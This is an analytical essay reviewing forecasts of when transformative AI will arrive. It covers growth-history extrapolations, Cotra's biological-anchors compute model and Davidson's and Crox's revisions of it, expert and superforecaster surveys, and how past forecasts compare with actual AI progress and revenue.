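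Garfinkel found no clear acceleration even when he took such figures at face value. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700. He estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for steady growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of exactly 1, when any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. That is true, but it does not establish acceleration if the data cannot rule out zero.

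The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration, showed how much the evidence for it depends on the uncertain estimate of world population in the year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. Starting from 4 million people, it would have reached 52 billion by the year 1, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But suppose the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation then gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million, which is close enough to the usual estimates that growth may hardly have sped up.

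Christiano accepted that the figures for this period might be too poor to use. But he thought discarding them would mostly leave the question open, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel still argued for a one-off jump in growth, spread over a few centuries. Roodman's results give this view some support. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 1 in 10 chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820.

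Explosive growth can be forecast even if past growth came in sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson models the past as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and extrapolates to a new era in which output doubles in days or weeks. His forecast is even less secure than Roodman's because it rests on so few past eras. Garfinkel's objection seriously undermines the predicted dates, since without reliable early data points, one cannot tell from a curve whether explosive growth would come in 2043, in 2093 or never.

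### The historical case against long extrapolation

Better data would not settle whether the past has a pattern that will continue. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history works, on which technical experts have no special authority. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed a general law of acceleration based on the rate at which coal output doubled and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

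The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that each technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. His argument requires each new technology to arrive on time, which a record of past successions cannot guarantee. His economic forecasts have done badly so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no clear sign of the acceleration in growth he expected. Between 2001 and 2024, US economic growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

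The same criticism applies to the forecast that growth will continue at 2% or 3% until 2100, because it also assumes a past pattern will last. Davidson's trial method is less open to this criticism because it doesn't rely on a law of progress. But it does rely on a judgment about which past projects resemble AGI, and raising the assumed first-year chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the estimated chance of success by 2080 from 5% to 27%.

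## Forecasts from computing power

Davidson estimates a 44% chance that AI arrives by 2080, and 35 of those percentage points come from Cotra's forecast. Cotra estimates how much computation is needed to train transformative AI and forecasts its arrival in the first year that a developer could afford that much. Researchers have since measured much of what determines how much computation a developer can afford, such as chip prices and spending, so this is the easiest of the long-range forecasts to check.

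### From a brain to a training bill

An AI system learns by trial and error. It makes an attempt, finds out how well it did, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the total computation as

training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that the system performs per second when it runs at human speed. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds the system has to act before it learns whether it did well. The part in brackets is the number of attempts the system needs, which rises with its number of parameters, P. K and α describe how quickly the number of attempts rises as P increases.

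Cotra bases her estimate of F on the human brain. Her central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. She allows ten times as many for AI because engineers may design it less well than evolution designed brains.

To get from F to P, Cotra looks at existing AI systems, which typically perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Human speeds of reading, talking and reacting suggest processing between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Together these ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, and she settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of connections between neurons in a brain.

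Cotra's largest source of uncertainty is the effective horizon, which is how long a system must work before it learns how well it did. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible. A system that learns to predict the next word of a text finds out immediately whether it was right, but one that could learn research only by completing whole projects might wait months for each result. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the computation needed for training by about 32 million (10^7.5), the number of seconds in a year. That accounts for nearly all of the spread in her brain-based estimates, whose medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

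Cotra gives reasons for both ends of the range. A system that answers customers' phone calls mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, which it can learn a word at a time even though a call lasts minutes. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary of the method, adds that a system trained only to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating the step. But evolution shaped human abilities over generations that each lasted years, and some of those abilities may be impossible to learn from quick feedback. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought Cotra had overestimated the computing power needed to learn the important tasks.

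Three of Cotra's six "biological anchors" assume short, medium and long horizons, respectively. Her genome anchor assumes the system needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Her lifetime anchor starts from what one brain computes while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second, thirty years (about 10^9 seconds) comes to 10^24 operations, only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra shifted some probability away from such low figures. Her evolution anchor, the highest, adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, nearly all of them tiny worms. Karnofsky considers it very conservative, because machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors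 and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

### When someone could afford it

Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a system ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days, weeks or months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected the gap to close as the price of computation halved every 2.5 years, better algorithms halved the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, and developers spent more. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, then grow more slowly.

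A rough calculation shows why her central date falls around 2050. If a developer can spend at most $1 trillion, the cost has to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. Cheaper chips halve the cost every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve it about every 3 years, so together they take about 27 years, until 2048, to halve it 20 times. Meanwhile, a budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every 2.5 years reaches $1 trillion in 2050.

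Cotra's full model covers the whole range of training requirements and gives about a 50% chance that someone will be able to afford the training by 2050, 70% by 2080 and 80% by 2100.

In 2020 Cotra described a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. That is close to a virtual worker, so Davidson could reasonably use her dates in his tree. But her model estimates when the computation becomes affordable, and developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a system millions of attempts at a task like running a laboratory. Karnofsky reports that, for this reason, Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years. He reports that she also thought it was probably too pessimistic about dates more than 50 years away, because researchers might well have found a cheaper method by then.

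### How far the inputs move the date

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Part of the change came from correcting a mistake about prices. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used as a reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers used more of their chips' capacity. Computation in 2020 had therefore been nearly ten times cheaper than she had thought. But at the growth rates in her model, a tenfold difference in price shifts the forecast by only about three years.

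Cotra also lowered the level of capability she required of AI, and listed this as her most important reason for the new median. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research, since such systems could soon build more capable ones. The 2040 median is therefore partly a date for less capable AI, and would have to be somewhat later to apply to a virtual worker in Davidson's tree.

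Cotra's model gave a much later date when it was run with forecasts from a tournament held in the same year. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, answered questions in the tournament that correspond roughly to some of the model's inputs. Rose Hadshar put their answers into the model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023).

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
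|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
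| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Growth in spending makes the most difference. The largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million on the superforecasters' figures and about $1 trillion on Cotra's. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but they were asked about only a single image-recognition test. Cotra's model also caps how much algorithms can improve in total, which limits the effect of faster progress.

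The superforecasters' forecast of spending soon proved too low. Hadshar notes that by 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than they predicted for 2024. They were also too pessimistic about the price of computation, as was Cotra, though to a lesser extent.

Even these inputs would change Davidson's result only modestly. They give a 35% chance by 2070 and 50% by about 2090, so perhaps 43% by 2080. Davidson had already cut Cotra's 70% for 2080 to 50%. Replacing that 50% with 43% would lower his overall chance of arrival from 44% to 39%.

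The training requirement, which the superforecasters did not estimate, matters at least as much. At Cotra's growth rates, it would take about 20 years to cover the seven orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest brain-based medians. Nobody has a good way to measure the requirement before someone trains such a system.

### Davidson's successor model

In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He built it around effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, every operation afterwards counts as ten. For the largest training run,

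effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The three quantities multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude per year. Cotra extended each trend separately. In Davidson's model, each trend depends on how much people invest in it, and AI systems speed up the trends by doing a growing share of the research.

Davidson modeled when AI could readily do all cognitive tasks, meaning that firms could profitably hand over the work within a year if they made it a priority. His median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model, although he used the same range of training requirements. His date is earlier because of higher spending, AI's help with research, and the possibility of making up for less capable AI by running it on enormous amounts of computing power. He left out any shortage of training data and any delay between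 developing an AI system and putting it to work.

His central estimate was that training such AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. The largest training run he mentions used about 3 × 10^24, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude fewer. In the model, effective compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would have taken 29 years, until about 2051. The full model gives an earlier date because it includes AI's help with research and a surge in investment.

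### Crox's check of the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. The computation in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold. A table in the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives slightly slower growth in computation, 3.6-fold, for a total of 10.7-fold. At 12-fold a year, 11.5 orders of magnitude take about 11 years instead of 29.

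The worst error was in the forecast for algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI puts the rate at about 200%. Over six years, algorithms would become about five times as efficient at the lower rate and more than 700 times as efficient at the higher one.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, the study of image recognition behind Davidson's conversion rate between research and computation. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at something nobody has built. Later research suggested that progress would instead be faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. It is slowest on easy tasks like the image test, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and faster on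 hard ones like work at the frontier of AI. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model reaches full automation in 2040. Crox started from that date, and in his version of the model the faster growth rates alone bring it forward to late 2034. The median of 2043 comes from running the model many times with varied inputs.

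Crox's second change was to lower the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024, whose effective compute he estimated at about 10^27, could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He combined these figures with Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The lower requirement alone brings the date forward to 2032, and the two changes together bring it to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and other uncertainties, Crox arrived at an average of about 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035.

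Astral Codex Ten credits the 2030 date mostly to algorithms, but Crox attributes only about half of the change to faster growth in computation and algorithms combined, and the other half to the lower training requirement. The growth rates are based on measurements. The 2.5% behind the lower requirement is Crox's judgement within a range of 1% to 10%, and he admits that it is hard to ground in data. The growth rates alone point to the mid-2030s, so someone who doubts the 2.5% has little reason to forecast a date as early as 2030.

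Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every economic task by the end of 2026, has clearly failed. His central scenario, in which AI could automate half of AI research by the end of 2027 and all of it a year later, is still open. Spending, at least, has gone far beyond what the superforecasters expected. Crox cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, more than their figures imply for 2050.

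The threefold rate for algorithms is uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some improvements may also help only one family of models, in which case they should not count as lasting progress. In his most conservative scenario, Crox halved the rate to 1.5-fold a year, sharply slowed the growth of computing power and widened the gap between 1% and 100% automation to eight orders of magnitude. The scenario still put full automation in the mid-2030s. The threefold rate could also be too low. Crox takes the gains between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models as a sign that algorithms may have begun to improve faster.

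### What became of the objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued that Cotra's whole method was unsound. He didn't believe that anyone could estimate how much computation AI needs by studying brains or evolution. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as airliners became possible through new engineering methods rather than more spending on those of 1900. Because many people were looking for new ways to build AI, he expected it to arrive well before 2050.

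Astral Codex Ten judges that Yudkowsky was right about the date but not, so far, about the reason, because AI has improved mainly through larger training runs and steady gains in efficiency. The best candidate for a new method is reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. They have weakened the link between training computation and ability. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better base model, and that OpenAI may have found other kinds of training more effective than scaling up the base model. If so, a forecast that counts only the size of training runs leaves out a main source of recent progress, so its dates are too late.

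Astral Codex Ten points out that using only the human brain as an anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change Cotra's result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The much-ridiculed worms therefore made little difference to the date. This does not answer Yudkowsky's deeper doubt, because the brain estimate could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and Crox's lower requirement comes from observing AI systems, without reference to biology.

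The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly amounts to an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it will eventually become affordable, even the amount needed to repeat evolution. That was a fair description of the later part of Cotra's forecast, but it has mattered little so far because spending has grown and algorithms have improved so quickly. A criticism Nostalgebraist made almost in passing turned out to be more important: the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition.

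Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for some of the most important growth rates. The results support his objection, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Whether growth can continue

Growth of more than tenfold a year cannot last long, because part of it comes from spending that rises about 2.5-fold a year. Crox expected this growth to become very difficult to sustain after about 2030, when a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next system and about as much again to offer that system to customers. He also estimated that electricity would limit a single training run to about 10^29 operations, chips and data to about 10^30, and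 communication between chips to about 10^31. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would reach the electricity limit around 2029, although developers could postpone this by spreading a run over several sites.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, was more optimistic about the next few years. It extended the trends in computing, power and data to 2030 and found that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. Chip supply has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029.

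Money could run short sooner if investors lost confidence in AI. Existing data centres would survive a crash, and stronger companies could buy them cheaply. But the crash would discourage investment in new chip factories, which take years to build, so the supply of computing power could grow slowly for a long time afterwards.

The table below illustrates how much such a slowdown could matter. It assumes that effective compute at the end of 2026 will be six orders of magnitude short of what a virtual worker requires. This is somewhat more than Crox's estimate of the gap for 2024 systems, to allow for the possibility that he was too optimistic.

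| Yearly growth in effective compute | Comparable to | Time to close the gap | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 times | The recent rate | 6 years | 2032 |
| 2 times | Slightly below the late stages of Crox's conservative scenario | 20 years | 2046 |
| 1.3 times | No growth in computing power, and algorithms improving only as fast as Cotra assumed | 53 years | 2079 |

Even in the slowest case, AI arrives just before Davidson's deadline of 2080. With growth of 1.3 times a year, AI would miss the deadline if the gap were much larger than six orders of magnitude, but with growth of 2 times a year, the gap would have to exceed 16 orders of magnitude. It would probably take both slow growth and a large gap to delay AI past 2080.

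All three cases assume that more effective compute eventually produces a virtual worker. If current methods cannot learn some essential ability at any scale, the arrival date depends on when someone invents a better method, which is hard to predict from trends in computing power.

### A deliberate halt

Cotra did not model outside events that might stop AI research, and Crox left political limits out of his scenarios, so their dates apply only if nobody deliberately stops AI. Governments could probably stop it if enough of them agreed, because advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Governments have long restricted nuclear power and human cloning. But AI could bring far more money and military power than cloning, and any country that kept going could gain a large advantage over those that stopped.

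A partial halt to AI research might delay advanced AI by less time than the halt lasts. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes what could happen if work on algorithms stopped while companies kept building and improving chips. When the work resumed, developers would have much more computing power and could run more AI researchers from the start, so progress could be faster than if they had never paused. To avoid this, a halt would also have to cover chip production.

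Suppose growth stopped completely now for 20 years and did not speed up afterwards to make up the lost ground. The dates in the table would move to 2052, 2066 and 2099, and only the slowest case would fall after the 2080 deadline. If growth resumed at its recent rate, the halt would have to last about 48 years to keep a virtual worker from arriving by 2080.

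## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

The survey Davidson used asked two groups of AI researchers nearly the same question. One group's answers implied about a 60% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2080, while the other's implied only about 30%.

### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The other group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning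 that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2138.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the second group put it 77 years later.

Slow adoption does not explain the difference, because respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reprint this instruction in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their report on the 2023 edition of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nonetheless describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

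The preceding questions may explain more of the gap between forecasts for full automation and forecasts for tasks in general. Before respondents in 2023 gave a date for full automation, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Grace and colleagues say it is unclear why the gap is so large.

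AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has repeated the survey three times. The newest edition dates from December 2024, but the group did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new results and the earlier HLMI dates.

| Year of survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
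| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016, so new wording cannot explain the small change in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between those years. The date changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, probably in large part because OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period.

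For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

Using the later editions would raise Davidson's survey figure but barely change his total, because he gave the survey a weight of only 15%. Raising the figure from 45% to 65% would increase his estimated chance of arrival by 2080 by three points, from 44% to 47%. The surveys are more useful as a warning about all the other forecasts of this kind, since a change of wording that should make no difference moved the forecast date by more than half a century.

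### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants worked in teams, and the Institute paid them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because a forecast for 2060 can't be checked any time soon, it also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

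*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports superforecasters' predictions for "advanced AI" and "transformative AI", two terms with very different meanings. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, but their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was only 3.75%.

"Advanced AI" is a single system that passes four tests, none of which requires it to do paid work. It has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with someone trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields of expertise, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

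"Transformative AI" means only that world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. This growth threshold is half the one for explosive growth and somewhat below the range in Cotra's use of the term.

A third question falls between these two. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked how likely AGI was by 2070. It defined AGI as either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would.

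| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Chance of growth above 15% by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% |
| Chance of growth above 15% by 2100, in the tournament | 2.75% | 19% |
| Chance of growth above 15% by 2100, in the later survey | 3% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate falls by a factor of about four, from at least 50% for advanced AI that passes tests to 13% for AGI that can replace human labour. It is lower by a further factor of about three and a half when the question is about growth. Measured in ratios, each change in the question accounts for roughly half of the total gap.

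The definitions probably do not explain all of the first drop. The tournament also asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which suggests roughly 40% by 2070. Months later, when the Institute asked them directly about AGI, without payment or discussion, they said 13%. Bostrom might use a looser definition, but how the Institute collected the answers may also have mattered.

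The tournament question closest to explosive growth (above 30%) was about growth above 15%. Explosive growth is less likely, so the superforecasters' chance of it by 2100 should be below 3%, about a tenth of Davidson's estimate. But their forecasts are inconsistent, because they gave 15% growth a slightly higher chance by 2070 than by 2100. The AI specialists' median chance of 15% growth by 2100 was 25% in the tournament and 5% in the later survey. Only five of the specialists who took both answered the question in the tournament, while 23 answered it in the survey.

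Probabilities this low are also sensitive to how people express them. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a survey of the public in which people's estimates of the risk of human extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when they gave odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they gave percentages. An Institute employee replied that superforecasters were probably less affected because they are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

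Dividing each group's median probability of rapid growth by its median probability of AI that could replace human labour gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought rapid growth would be once such AI existed. The result is 29% for the superforecasters (3.75% divided by 13%) and 64% for the experts (16% divided by 25%), compared with Davidson's 60%. Dividing one median by another is crude, and Davidson's figure is for growth twice as fast, with more time for it to happen. The superforecasters therefore differed from Davidson on both steps of his argument, while the experts differed mainly on when the AI would arrive.

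Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds about the risks during four months of discussion.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. This time AGI meant commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to a virtual worker, except that the AI can fall short on up to 10% of those tasks.

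The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which suggests perhaps 70% by 2080, Davidson's deadline. That matches the best guess Cotra made in 2020.

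The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In 2022 they had been far more sceptical than the experts. Part of the change must come from the definition, which leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. But the rise from 13% by 2070 is hard to explain unless they also changed their minds substantially.

The panel was more cautious about how AI will affect society. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and another 35% that it would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. American growth stayed at about 2% a year as electricity spread, so the single outcome the experts considered most likely is compatible with no acceleration in growth, at least by 2040.

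Forecasts on public forecasting sites give earlier dates. In October 2022, the median on Metaculus was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a stricter one. By early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s. Such sites have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that events mostly happened about as often as the forecasts implied, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But those forecasts looked ahead from hours to years, so the result is little help in judging forecasts made decades ahead.

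Some of the earliest predicted dates for advanced AI come from people who work on it. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Such an agent might fall well short of a top worker in many jobs, so it could arrive years before a virtual worker.

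Paul Christiano made a more sweeping forecast the same month in a lecture series, published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects that within a year or two, AI will start automating AI research and progress will become much faster as a result. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Such agents would easily qualify as virtual workers, but "could soon" doesn't specify a date or a probability.

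Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% of the whole sample thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Answers like these can't be used in Davidson's tree, because an AGI that already exists has plainly not been enough for explosive growth.

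### How the forecasters have done

The long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but many shorter-range ones can. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 questions from its forecasting tournament. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, however, and according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters underestimated it by more. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

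The standing panel also underestimated AI progress on a hard programming test. In 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

AI researchers' forecasts were no better for mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that almost no one had foreseen this. Even Benjamin Todd,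 who writes about AI and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd attributes his own misses partly to assuming, in early 2025, a pace about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued.

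A group of 421 people did much better when they forecast what would happen in 2025, in a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They were mostly early in their careers and had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, though it is unclear whether that includes robots. Epoch AI describes the question as covering every task, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

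When Epoch AI scored the forecasters' predictions, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a set of open-ended machine learning problems. They overestimated performance on a test of ordinary software repairs, forecasting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, at least over a single year, but this group followed the field closely and already expected it to move fast.

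### From test scores to the economy

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. The survey therefore does not show that people who expect HLMI soon are right. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters. The machine learning problems in the survey, for example, were self-contained and gave quick feedback, unlike research on a real system with millions of lines of code.

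The forecasters' record on the economy is quite different from their record on tests. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that this only makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little. This is a fair reason not to trust someone's economic forecast just because they were right about FrontierMath. But the small effect so far is weak evidence against explosive growth later, because Davidson's argument requires AI that can do nearly all remote work, and AI that does only part of it could have little economic effect.

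Revenue shows what customers will pay for, so it measures AI's economic effect more directly than test scores do, though less directly than GDP. Forecasts of revenue were also too low. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they reached $100 billion by July. This suggests that firms are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output of over $100 trillion, so revenue could keep beating forecasts for some time before GDP showed much effect.

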